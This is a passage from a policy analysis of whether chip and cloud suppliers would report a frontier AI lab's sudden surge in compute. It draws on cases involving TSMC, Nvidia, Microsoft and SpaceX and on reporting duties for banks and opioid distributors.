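The best chance of a timely warning would be a current report from the neocloud. If the neocloud depended heavily on the lab, it might have to disclose a new contract within four business days, and it might want to announce the deal anyway to impress investors. But the contract would cover only 80,000 of the 600,000 new chips, and it would look like one of many large AI deals that year. If the contract could be ended on short notice, the neocloud could also argue, as SpaceX did, that it didn't have to file anything.

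Investors get figures sooner from companies listed in Taiwan, including TSMC and several large server makers, which must publish each month's total revenue by the tenth of the next month. Each company could publish two reports during an eight-week surge, but these would combine the lab's orders with every other customer's. They would also exclude any chips the makers had delivered to cloud providers earlier.

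Eight weeks of unusual demand could therefore easily pass without any filing that revealed its full size. None of these filings would show that the lab had assigned all its new chips to research. If the lab were publicly listed, its next quarterly report would show its total spending on compute, which no single supplier could provide. That report would come after a similar delay.

Private suppliers generally don't have to file any of these reports. The public knows the terms of Anthropic's large commitments to the private neoclouds Nscale and Lambda mainly because Anthropic described them in its prospectus. If a private lab rented its extra chips from private neoclouds, neither side would have to tell investors at large about the order.

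## What suppliers did when a client's orders or use came into question

Securities filings could easily miss a surge in a lab's demand, so a government would depend on suppliers choosing to share what only they knew. There is no public record of a supplier deciding whether to report a frontier lab for unusual demand. The closest evidence comes from suppliers whose clients were suspected of other things, such as breaking export rules.

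### TSMC and the chip inside a Huawei processor

US export rules have barred TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei since September 2020. In 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC. TechInsights told TSMC before publishing the finding, and TSMC then notified the US Commerce Department, according to an unnamed source in Reuters' *TSMC told US of chip in Huawei product after TechInsights finding* (2024).

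TSMC acted quickly once it learned that a client might be passing its chips to Huawei. It notified the US Commerce Department about two weeks before Reuters published its story on 23 October, and it shipped nothing to the suspected client after 11 October. It also told Taiwan's economic ministry but didn't identify the client, according to Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024). Press reports later named the client as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing any business with Huawei.

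Another account gives TSMC more of the credit. DIGITIMES Asia's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* reports that TSMC contacted US authorities after receiving a suspicious order that resembled Huawei's processor. TSMC could have noticed the resemblance because a manufacturer receives the physical design of every chip it makes, and TSMC had made an earlier Ascend chip before the ban. The two accounts could both be true if the warning from TechInsights led TSMC to recheck its orders. Either way, TSMC had already made the chip that TechInsights found, so its checks had failed at least once.

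It is also unclear whether TSMC told Commerce anything new. SiliconANGLE's *TSMC notifies US of potential attempt to make Huawei chip* (2024) cites an earlier press report that the department was already investigating whether TSMC had made chips for Huawei. But that report appeared after TSMC notified the department, so the notice may have prompted the investigation.

TSMC had good reasons to report. Its revenue was about $90 billion in 2024, so it could afford to lose one client, and TechInsights was going to publish its findings anyway. Both TSMC and its client may have violated US export rules, which allow lower penalties for companies that report their own violations. Commerce may also treat a deliberate failure to disclose a serious violation as an aggravating factor.

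About a month after the report, Commerce ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers in general. In April 2025, the press reported that the company could be fined $1 billion or more.

### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore data-centre company that split off from a Chinese gaming firm in 2023. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. When Nvidia vetted Megaspeed as a prospective customer, Megaspeed had no reported revenue and its ownership had just passed to an apparent shell company. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told two House committees on 2 December 2026 that the review had found no red flags.

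Aaron Bartnick, a technology security official under President Biden, told *The New York Times* that Megaspeed's ownership claims and possible ties to sanctioned companies should have made Nvidia hesitate. The newspaper's investigation, which ABS News Service's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reproduces, used trade records to trace nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products to a Megaspeed subsidiary in Malaysia. Most came through the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under US sanctions. Reporters could trace many of the shipments without access to Nvidia's files, though Nvidia may not have known where every chip was.

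Commerce became suspicious through its own monitoring, not a tip from Nvidia. According to a timeline published by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list the following month. Teter testified that he ordered this because Megaspeed had refused to let Nvidia check its Malaysian facilities. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, similarly traced the company's suspicions to a visit where Megaspeed wouldn't let staff inspect servers still in their boxes, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). The refusal may well have prompted Nvidia's decision, but the timing suggests that the records request contributed too.

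Nvidia didn't tell the US government that it had put Megaspeed on the list, Teter said. It cut off Megaspeed without explaining why to the officials who were investigating the company. Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off, according to a Bloomberg finding reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). A warning might have been useful, because officials who knew of Nvidia's decision could have watched the middlemen more closely.

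Nvidia contacted the government about Megaspeed, but perhaps not to warn it. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed Commerce investigators about the case, and they declined to meet, according to unnamed officials cited in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). House members later asked Teter whether Huang had wanted this kind of contact as a favour to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive with whom Huang has acknowledged an affair. Teter replied that one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026).

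Commerce later paused its investigation. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the pause to Nvidia's intervention, but unnamed sources in the Public Trust Tracker timeline say the Justice Department asked for the pause because it was running a criminal inquiry.

Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, ended its contract with Megaspeed for data centre space in Malaysia after the US investigation began. It told its lenders that another company would take over the space but gave no reason, according to News Quantified, which cites Bloomberg. Nothing public shows whether it also spoke to officials.

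### Nvidia's denials and Huang's testimony

Nvidia repeatedly disputed claims that smugglers were getting its chips into China. In May 2025, the month Commerce requested the Megaspeed records, Huang told reporters that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In October, a spokesman said that employees who had just visited Megaspeed had found no such evidence. The company also dismissed as "farfetched" a report that smugglers had supplied the Chinese lab DeepSeek through "phantom data centers", according to AllMind. In November 2026, Nvidia said that investigators had "debunked" the claims about Megaspeed, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026).

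The inspections behind these denials may not have accounted for all the chips. Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand of its newest chips in Megaspeed's data centres, far fewer than Megaspeed had imported, according to Bloomberg findings repeated in Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. Nvidia said it had also checked warehouses and confirmed that the hardware hadn't gone to China, but it declined to say whether the stored chips accounted for the difference.

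On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He also said he first heard of the government's Megaspeed investigation in 2024, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). If so, Nvidia stopped the sales at least five months after its chief executive learned of the investigation. According to The Straits Times' account of the hearing, Huang learned only in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier date.

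*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. Huang said that Nvidia, which sells largely through middlemen, could not control every later sale. This is a serious legal defence, since exporters generally have no duty to report a suspicious customer. A Justice Department official has said the department has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The denials would amount to concealment only if Nvidia had known they were false, and nobody has shown that it did.

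Nvidia has also opposed rules that would make chips easier to track. In August 2025, after members of Congress proposed that exported AI chips include a way to verify their location, Nvidia's chief security officer argued publicly against building back doors and kill switches into chips, because hackers could exploit them. This argument is stronger against switches that disable a chip than against location checks, which need not give anyone control of the chip.

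Teter told the House committees that Nvidia's chips had no "inherent tracking mechanism" and compared them to Toyota trucks that ended up with the militant group ISIS. But a full rack of Nvidia's AI chips costs roughly $3 million, far more than a truck, and in late 2025 Nvidia built optional software that could help customers verify where their chips are. A supplier that can't locate its chips has less to tell a government, so Nvidia's position on tracking also affects how often it will have to decide whether to report.

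Criminal cases have focused on people further down the supply chain. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people tied to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of US technology, including Nvidia chips, to China. One has pleaded guilty. If the charges are true, insiders at a supplier took part in the diversion instead of reporting it. The Commerce and Justice departments count 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

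### Nvidia and DeepSeek

Nvidia also worked directly with DeepSeek, whose models drew attention in early 2025 because they rivalled leading American ones but had needed far less computing power. In January 2026, Representative John Moolenaar, relying on documents his committee had obtained from Nvidia, told the Commerce Department that the company had helped DeepSeek refine models that the Chinese military later used (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). In his letter, he noted Nvidia's explanation that it worked with DeepSeek to promote the wider AI "ecosystem" and improve its own products (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026).

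Nvidia's collaboration with DeepSeek comes closest to a case of a supplier learning about a lab's research. Nvidia's engineers could learn how DeepSeek was making its models more efficient, which an order for chips would not have revealed. Congress learned of the collaboration from company documents, about a year after the models had become famous. DeepSeek was unusual for how little compute it needed, so a rule that flagged only large orders could have missed it.

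### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale. Calcalist reported that the unit's unofficial motto for the project was "a million calls an hour". Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September, its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud storage and AI services.

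Smith (2025) explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft never opened the client's files. Staff examined business records such as financial statements, internal documents and emails. They found evidence that the client used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of *The Guardian*'s report. This suggests that a supplier can learn enough from usage records to act, provided it knows what to look for.

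Microsoft had held most of these records all along. Press reports earlier in 2025 had described how the Israeli military used Azure in the war in Gaza, according to AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025). Microsoft reviewed the matter and announced in May that it had found no evidence to date that its technology had harmed people there. The later review tested a more specific allegation. *The Guardian* also had sources outside Microsoft with information that, Smith acknowledged, the company could not get because of its privacy commitments.

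Microsoft cut off the services 50 days after the article's publication, almost as long as the hypothetical lab needed to triple its capacity. GeekWire, citing *The Guardian*, reported that Unit 8200 moved its data out of Azure in early August and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. The unit may therefore no longer have needed the storage when Microsoft acted. Amazon did not respond to *The Guardian*'s request for comment.

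No law appears to have required Microsoft to report its client, which was part of a government. Microsoft cut off some services under its standard terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and told the client, its own employees and the public about the decision. Cutting off only some services also limited what Microsoft could lose, because it kept supplying cybersecurity services to Israel while responding to employees and activists who wanted it to end the relationship.

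### Musk's statement about Anthropic's compute

In May 2026, after SpaceX agreed to rent its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, Elon Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would supply AI labs that took the right steps to make AI good for humanity. It would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Musk had spent time with Anthropic's senior staff the week before and was impressed by their work on safety. Willison (2026) quotes the posts in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* and presumes that Musk would decide what counted as harm.

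The legal basis for this right is unclear. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, found no clause granting it in the press release and could not tell whether the contract contained one. SpaceX later went public without filing the contract. SpaceX can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice without alleging any harm, but an eight-week surge would be over before the notice expired.

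SpaceX does not appear to have used or tested this right. In his posts, Musk wrote about taking compute back but did not mention telling a government. SpaceX could cut off a client it considered dangerous without saying why, as Nvidia did when it stopped selling to Megaspeed. Officials would have to ask whether SpaceX was acting on evidence of danger or wanted the chips for its own models, though it would lose a large share of its revenue either way.

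### Who raised the alarm

The table compares the five cases. "Speed" means how long the supplier took to respond after the first known warning, except in the DeepSeek case, where it means how long officials took to learn of the collaboration.

| Case | What the supplier could see | Who raised the alarm | Whom the supplier told | Speed | What the supplier could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC and Huawei | Chip designs and orders | TechInsights, by most accounts | US and Taiwanese governments | Probably within weeks | A client, and possibly $1 billion or more in fines |
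| Nvidia and Megaspeed | Customer checks, site visits and some sales data | US Commerce Department | No US agency, about the no-sell decision | At least five months, if Huang learned of the investigation in 2024 | Up to billions of dollars in sales |
| Nvidia and DeepSeek | Technical work on the lab's models | A House committee | The committee, through documents | About a year after the models became famous | Business with Chinese AI developers |
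| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Storage and AI use, but not content | *The Guardian* | The client, employees and the public | 50 days | Israeli defence contracts |
| SpaceX and Anthropic | Capacity, power use and what Anthropic chose to share | Nobody so far | Nobody so far | Not tested | About $3.1 billion a month |

Outsiders seem to have raised the alarm in the four cases where a client's conduct came into question, except possibly in TSMC's case, where a suspicious order may have come first. The suppliers often held evidence that could help confirm a suspicion, but they didn't recognise what it meant, or didn't act on it, until someone else asked.

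This is discouraging for early warning about an American lab, because outsiders would have less evidence. TechInsights could buy a Huawei processor and open it, and reporters could follow Megaspeed's imports through customs records. A lab that switches its chips in Texas from serving customers to research leaves no such evidence. An outsider would probably need a source inside the lab or one of its suppliers.

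### Whether a legal duty changed the response

None of these suppliers appears to have had a clear duty to report its client, so the cases show how suppliers behave when the law forbids a sale but doesn't require a report, not how well a reporting duty would work. TSMC and Nvidia were both subject to US export controls, but only TSMC is known to have warned the Commerce Department about its client. TSMC had physical evidence that it might have broken the rules itself, while Nvidia had a client that wouldn't open some boxes and could still say it didn't know where the chips had gone.

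Nvidia also had some legal incentive to report Megaspeed. Under a policy announced in 2023, Commerce can count a useful tip about someone else's violation in a company's favour if that company later faces a penalty. This incentive is weak for a company that doesn't expect a penalty, and it evidently wasn't enough to make Nvidia report its no-sell decision.

Publicity may explain what the suppliers did as much as the law does. TSMC knew that TechInsights would soon publish, and Microsoft had already read about its client in *The Guardian*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, months before *The New York Times* published its investigation, and told no one in government at the time. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of law and publicity, especially since the suppliers also differed in how much they knew.

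The clients were also very different from an American frontier lab. They were foreign companies or a foreign military unit, and most were suspected of breaking a rule. A supplier would probably find it harder to report an important domestic client for research that broke no law. But it might have less reason to fear a fine for its own part, which could make reporting easier.

The public record also omits cases in which a supplier stayed silent and was never found out, and it may omit confidential reports. Suppose suppliers noticed 20 suspicious clients, confidentially reported ten and said nothing about the rest, and journalists later exposed three of the unreported cases. The public would know of only those three and could easily conclude that suppliers never report clients, even though they had reported half of them.

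## How reporting duties worked for banks and opioid distributors

TSMC, Nvidia and Microsoft apparently had no clear duty to report customers, but American banks and opioid distributors have had one for decades. Banks and distributors earn their money from the customers they have to report. Banks must report customers whose transactions look suspicious, and distributors, the wholesalers that supply pharmacies, must report unusual orders for opioids and other controlled drugs.

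### Suspicious activity reports

Banks send suspicious activity reports (SARs) to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a bank to report any completed or attempted transaction of at least $5,000 if it has reason to suspect that the money comes from a crime or that the customer is trying to evade other reporting rules. The bank must also report a transaction that the customer wouldn't normally make if it can find no reasonable explanation.

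A supplier would also recognise unusual demand by comparing a customer with its own past. But a suspicious activity report (SAR) has to be relevant to a possible violation of the law, and a lab doesn't break the law by tripling its compute.

The bank has 30 days to file after it first detects the relevant facts, or up to 60 if it can't identify a suspect. It must also phone the authorities about anything that needs immediate attention. If a supplier had the same 30 days and noticed an eight-week surge at the end of the second week, it could report the surge as late as the seventh week.

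A bank may not tell a customer about a suspicious activity report. If somebody subpoenas the report, the bank must refuse to hand it over and must notify FinCEN. The bank can still discuss possible fraud with the customer as long as it doesn't reveal the report, according to Law360's *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs*. Cloud contracts, by contrast, usually promise to warn the client.

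In return, a legal safe harbour protects the bank from lawsuits over the report or over not telling the customer about it. The protection also covers voluntary reports of possible violations, so a bank that isn't sure whether it has to report can file anyway.

Banks and other financial companies filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal year 2025, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million three years earlier (FinCEN, *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). Banks and credit unions filed 2.193 million in calendar year 2025 (Forvis Mazars, *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025*, 2026). The ten biggest filers accounted for about 45% of SARs in fiscal year 2024 (FinCEN, *Year in Review for FY 2024*, 2025).

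Financial companies also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports in fiscal 2025. They must file one whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash. These reports require no judgement, but customers can avoid them by splitting a large deposit into smaller ones.

Investigators use all these filings more to look up people they are already investigating than to find new cases. FinCEN reports that 88.6% of the cases that criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened in fiscal 2025 involved someone who already appeared in a filing, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with one. The 11.7% figure matters more for early warning. Banks also get little feedback. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track whether the reports were useful.

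Banks, like compute suppliers, each see only part of what a customer does, so American law also provides ways to combine their information. Banks that register with FinCEN can share information with each other about suspected money laundering, and more than 7,200 institutions had registered by 2025. They mentioned this sharing in about 65,000 suspicious activity reports, or 1.4% of the total. FinCEN can also send a suspect's name to almost 14,000 institutions and ask whether they have dealt with that person. It made 1,065 such requests in fiscal 2025, covering 6,883 suspects, and received more than 64,000 matches.

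### How heavy fines can make reports useless

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) showed how heavier fines for missed cases could make reports worse.

The model has one bank, one transaction and one agency. The bank can pay to examine the transaction, which gives it some evidence of whether the customer is laundering money, but not proof. It then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The report is too short to convey how suspicious the transaction looked, so the agency knows only whether the bank filed one. The agency then decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank didn't report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

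A bank that has examined a transaction and found nothing odd will still report it if

β × I × F > c

Here β is the chance that an ordinary-looking transaction is laundering, *I* is the chance that the agency would uncover unreported laundering, *F* is the fine and *c* is the cost of filing a report. The left side is the fine the bank can expect if it doesn't report the transaction, so a large enough *F* makes almost any transaction worth reporting.

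Suppose 1% of transactions are laundering and the bank's clue is right 90% of the time. A suspicious-looking transaction then has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, and an ordinary-looking one has a 0.11% chance. Examining a transaction costs $10, filing a report costs $100, and the agency uncovers 1% of unreported laundering. These invented numbers produce three kinds of behaviour:

| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Share of laundering the agency uncovers |
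|---|---|---|
| Low (none, for example) | Examines nothing and reports nothing | 9% |
| About $231,000 to $8.9 million | Examines everything and reports what looks suspicious | 67% |
| Above $8.9 million | Examines everything and reports everything | 9% |

In the model, the agency investigates each transaction in proportion to the chance that it involves laundering, which explains the last column. When the bank reports only what looks suspicious, the agency can investigate those transactions about 74 times as hard as the rest. When the bank reports everything, the reports carry no information, and the agency does no better than it would without them.

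The model also implies that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. An agency investigates more serious crimes harder, so a bank that stays quiet is more likely to be caught, and a smaller fine is enough to make it report. Takáts suggests lowering fines, temporarily exempting well-run banks from them, and charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a $100 fee would double the highest fine a government could impose without causing the bank to report everything.

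The evidence for crying wolf is mixed. As fines rose, the number of suspicious activity reports (SARs) filed by US banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. These trends fit the model, but prosecutors may also have changed their priorities after the attacks of September 2001.

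Italian banks, however, filed more reports after the authorities inspected them, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*). Regulators may therefore be able to put pressure on banks without getting too many useless reports, at least if they inspect the banks' work instead of only punishing failures to report.

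US regulators are now trying to reduce the burden on banks. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed letting banks concentrate on higher-risk customers and activities. In July, the Federal Reserve proposed focusing enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

### TD Bank's failure to look

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, reported too little. In October 2024, it pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to violating its duties under the Bank Secrecy Act, the law that governs suspicious activity reports (SARs). *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the Justice Department's account published by the IRS, describes a policy that executives called the "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets were not to rise from year to year even though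 the bank's profits and risks were growing.

The bank therefore postponed or cancelled improvements to its monitoring. From January 2018 to April 2024, it didn't automatically monitor most cheque activity or any domestic transfers between banks through the main clearing system. In all, it left 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored. It also told branches to stop filing internal reports on certain suspicious customers.

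Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank between 2019 and 2023. One of them gave bank employees over $57,000 in gift cards so they would keep processing its transactions. FinCEN found that the bank had wilfully failed to file suspicious activity reports on thousands of transactions worth about $1.5 billion.

The bank paid about $3 billion in penalties to several agencies. FinCEN had already penalised it in 2013 for failing to report activity connected with a Ponzi scheme, and regulators and the bank's own auditors repeatedly raised concerns over the following decade.

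TD Bank saved money mainly by not looking for suspicious activity, so in most cases it never had to decide whether to report a customer. Compute suppliers would save less this way, because they already keep usage records for billing. But they would have more reason to protect an individual client, since Anthropic is worth more to Amazon than any money launderer was to TD Bank.

### The rule on unusual opioid orders

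The opioid rule is a closer match for unusual compute demand because it covers orders. Since 1971, distributors have had to run a system that detects suspicious orders and report those orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The regulation, 21 CFR 1301.74(b), as reproduced on FindLaw, defines suspicious orders to include those that are unusually large or frequent, or that deviate substantially from a normal pattern. Congress has since written the same duty into a statute, according to DEA guidance.

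A distributor doesn't need evidence of a crime to report an order. In *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2017), the D.C. Circuit called the duty a "relatively modest one". Distributors provide basic facts, and the DEA combines reports from along the supply chain to find illegal activity. After reporting an order, the distributor must either refuse to ship it or investigate until it is satisfied that the drugs are unlikely to reach the black market.

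Distributors shipped billions of opioid pills and reported few orders as suspicious. About 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills entered the US market between 2006 and 2012, according to DEA data that *The Washington Post* published in 2019. McKesson, one of the three largest distributors, filled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs from its Colorado warehouse between 2008 and 2013. It reported 16 of them, the Justice Department said in 2017, when McKesson agreed to pay a $150 million penalty.

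### Masters Pharmaceutical

The DEA had already accused Masters, a smaller distributor, of failing to report suspicious orders from internet pharmacies. In 2009, Masters paid $500,000 to settle and promised to build a better system. Its new software compared each pharmacy's orders over 30 days with its highest monthly total in the previous six months. If the pharmacy exceeded that total, or ordered more often or in a different pattern than usual, the software held the order. Employees then had to call the pharmacy, check its explanation and look at what else it was selling.

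Masters' software worked, but its employees often bypassed it. They deleted some of the orders on hold and reduced others until they looked normal, then filled them without telling the DEA. One pharmacy explained its large oxycodone orders by saying it served two small nursing homes and was near a medical center. Masters had no record of the homes' names or how many people lived there. Employees also approved orders "with reservation" but kept their doubts from the DEA.

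Deleting and shrinking the orders is a clear example of concealment by a supplier with a duty to report. These changes may have reduced how much oxycodone Masters shipped, but they also hid the pharmacies' attempts to buy more. The D.C. Circuit considered such attempts powerful evidence that a pharmacy was operating illegally. A cloud provider could similarly persuade a lab to split a large reservation into several that each fell below a reporting threshold.

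The DEA revoked Masters' registration in 2015, which meant it could no longer sell controlled drugs, and the court upheld the decision in 2017. The main legal dispute was over how suspicious an order had to be before Masters had to report it. The DEA's administrative judge thought Masters had to report an order only if the drugs were likely to be diverted. The agency's head held that unusual size, pattern or frequency was enough unless the distributor dispelled the suspicion, and the court agreed.

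### Licensed doctors and a vague rule

Distributors argue that they only met demand that licensed doctors had created. Licensed pharmacies filled the doctors' prescriptions, and the DEA set limits on how much manufacturers could produce each year. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2019 that the DEA had raised the limit for oxycodone by more than 400% between 2002 and 2013.

This is a reasonable argument about who caused the epidemic but a weaker defence for failing to report. Legitimate prescriptions might explain why a pharmacy's orders had doubled, and the distributor could have checked. If it didn't, the rule still required a report. A cloud provider could likewise say that a lab's demand came from paying customers, but it would often be unable to check.

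Distributors also complain that the rule was vague. For nearly 50 years, the DEA offered little guidance beyond the text of the rule, according to Analysis Group's *Making the Right Call*. The law firm Frier Levitt points to McKesson's 2008 settlement with the DEA, which let the company ship an unusual order without reporting it if a detailed review found a legitimate purpose. The DEA later penalised McKesson for not reporting unusual orders. Hull (2018) notes in *DEA Administrative Decisions* that the industry was still asking for clearer rules after the Masters ruling.

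The disagreement between the DEA's head and its own judge suggests that the complaint about vagueness has some merit. A distributor could honestly have misread the rule in borderline cases. But vagueness doesn't explain why employees would edit orders, and it is hard to see how any reading of the rule could lead a distributor to report only 16 of 1.6 million orders.

Both defences came up in a lawsuit by Huntington, West Virginia, and surrounding Cabell County against McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora). The local governments said distributors had sent more than 81 million opioid pills to an area of about 100,000 people over eight years, roughly 100 pills per resident each year. They alleged that the companies "knew or should have known" that the orders exceeded any legitimate market, according to the Fourth Circuit's *Order Certifying Question* (2024).

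The distributors won the trial in 2022. The judge ruled that West Virginia's law on public nuisance (harm to the community as a whole) didn't cover companies that sold prescription drugs. He also found that the distributors had complied with their duty to report suspicious orders, as Carrier Management (2025) recounts. The federal appeals court then asked West Virginia's highest court to settle the nuisance question, but the state court declined, according to the law firm Dechert.

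In October 2025, the appeals court reversed both of the trial judge's findings and sent the case back. The distributors could have to pay for a $2.5 billion plan to repair the damage, according to JURIST's *Federal appeals court resurrects West Virginia opioid lawsuit* (2025). The ruling itself didn't order them to pay anything.

Most other communities had already settled with the three distributors, which agreed to pay up to $21 billion to resolve thousands of lawsuits by state and local governments. The distributors also agreed to fund an independent clearing house that combines their shipping data, so that each can see when a pharmacy is buying large amounts from several suppliers. They agreed to share this data only under pressure from the lawsuits, decades after the reporting rule took effect.

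### How compute differs

The table compares the three industries.

| | Banks | Opioid distributors | Suppliers of frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | Up to millions | Up to tens of thousands of pharmacies and hospitals | A handful of labs |
| Size of each client | Usually tiny | Usually small, but pharmacy chains are huge | Often billions of dollars a year |
| Clarity of the harm | Laundering is a crime, but single transactions are often ambiguous | Illegal sales are a crime, and overdose deaths can be counted | Growth is legal, and the danger is conjectural |
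| Ownership ties | Rare | Few | Common and often large |
| Regulator's ability to read reports | Large searchable database, but too many reports to read closely | Detailed sales data, but reports long scattered among local offices | Few enough to read closely, but no agency has experience with them |

The small number of labs makes reporting much more manageable. If suppliers used Masters' test, they would report any lab whose monthly use exceeded its highest level in the previous six months. Labs grow so fast that they would trigger this test almost constantly. But even if five labs each had six suppliers and every supplier reported every month, they would file 360 reports a year, which is fewer than the number of SARs FinCEN receives in an hour.

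These reports would also lose less value if suppliers filed too many. In Takáts's model, excessive reporting is harmful because a report can't convey how suspicious the bank was. A compute supplier could include the number of chips and the delivery dates, so officials could distinguish a 10% increase from a tripling even if suppliers reported both. Suppliers could still bury an important detail in long explanations, especially if heavy fines made them afraid to leave anything out.

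In other ways, compute suppliers may have more reason than drug distributors not to report a client. A distributor that loses one independent pharmacy loses little revenue, whereas SpaceX gets about a third of its revenue from one customer. The nearest equivalent in the drug industry is a national pharmacy chain such as Walgreens, which was one of AmerisourceBergen's largest customers and at one point owned more than a quarter of it. Ownership ties therefore aren't unique to AI, but Amazon and Google are suppliers that own large stakes in their client, and they could lose money on their shares by reporting that client.

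Laundering and illegal drug sales are also crimes that investigators can prove. When a distributor reports a pharmacy, the DEA can inspect the pharmacy and find out whether its prescriptions are real. If an agency confirmed that a lab had tripled its research compute, it would still have to decide whether this was dangerous, and it would have no past cases from which to estimate how often such a surge leads to harm.

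A regulator can also fail to use the information it receives, as the DEA did. Its ARCOS database tracks opioid sales from manufacturers and distributors to pharmacies, so the agency already had much of the evidence about who was buying too much. The DEA also has a central system for reports of suspicious orders, but the inspector general found in 2019 that it contained reports from only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors, because most companies sent theirs to local DEA offices.

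### What a duty would change for a compute supplier

A reporting duty would make it harder for a lab to punish the supplier that reported it. If every supplier had to report the same increase in demand, the lab couldn't avoid reports by switching suppliers, and no supplier would need to wait for others to volunteer. A safe harbour could protect suppliers from lawsuits over their reports, though it would have to include an exception to the Stored Communications Act. Banning suppliers from telling the client about a report would also help, although a lab that knew the reporting threshold could guess when its supplier had filed one.

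A reporting duty also lets the government fine companies that don't report. In an earlier example, a supplier with a $100 billion stake in a lab stayed silent because it expected to gain $0.8 billion by reporting the lab and lose $3.0 billion. A fine of $3 billion, about what TD Bank paid, would change that decision only if the supplier thought it had at least a 73% chance of being caught. If the duty also halved the supplier's losses from reporting, by making it harder for the lab to retaliate, a 23% chance would be enough.

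Catching a supplier that fails to report unusual demand should be easier than catching a bank that ignores a launderer. A regulator could compare the supplier's reports with its invoices, the lab's accounts and other suppliers' orders. It would need to do this regularly, because a supplier that expected no checks would have little to fear.

But penalties come slowly. TD Bank's failures began in 2014, and it pleaded guilty ten years later. The DEA first acted against Masters in 2008 and didn't revoke its registration until 2015. An eight-week surge in AI demand would end long before any penalty, so the threat of one would have to be enough to deter concealment.

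A duty to report wouldn't remove the supplier's financial interest in the client's growth. TD Bank and Masters both had reporting systems that appeared adequate, but TD Bank underfunded its system and Masters' staff tampered with the orders its software had flagged. A supplier with billions of dollars at stake could meet every reporting deadline and still describe each surge in demand in the most innocent way it could defend.

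## Proposals to make compute suppliers report

A rule that requires suppliers to report figures leaves them less room to explain away a surge in a client's demand than a rule that requires their opinion. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed both kinds since 2023. The proposals also differ in whether they cover American labs, apply to labs that supply their own compute, protect suppliers from lawsuits and combine information from several suppliers.

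### A know-your-customer scheme for clouds

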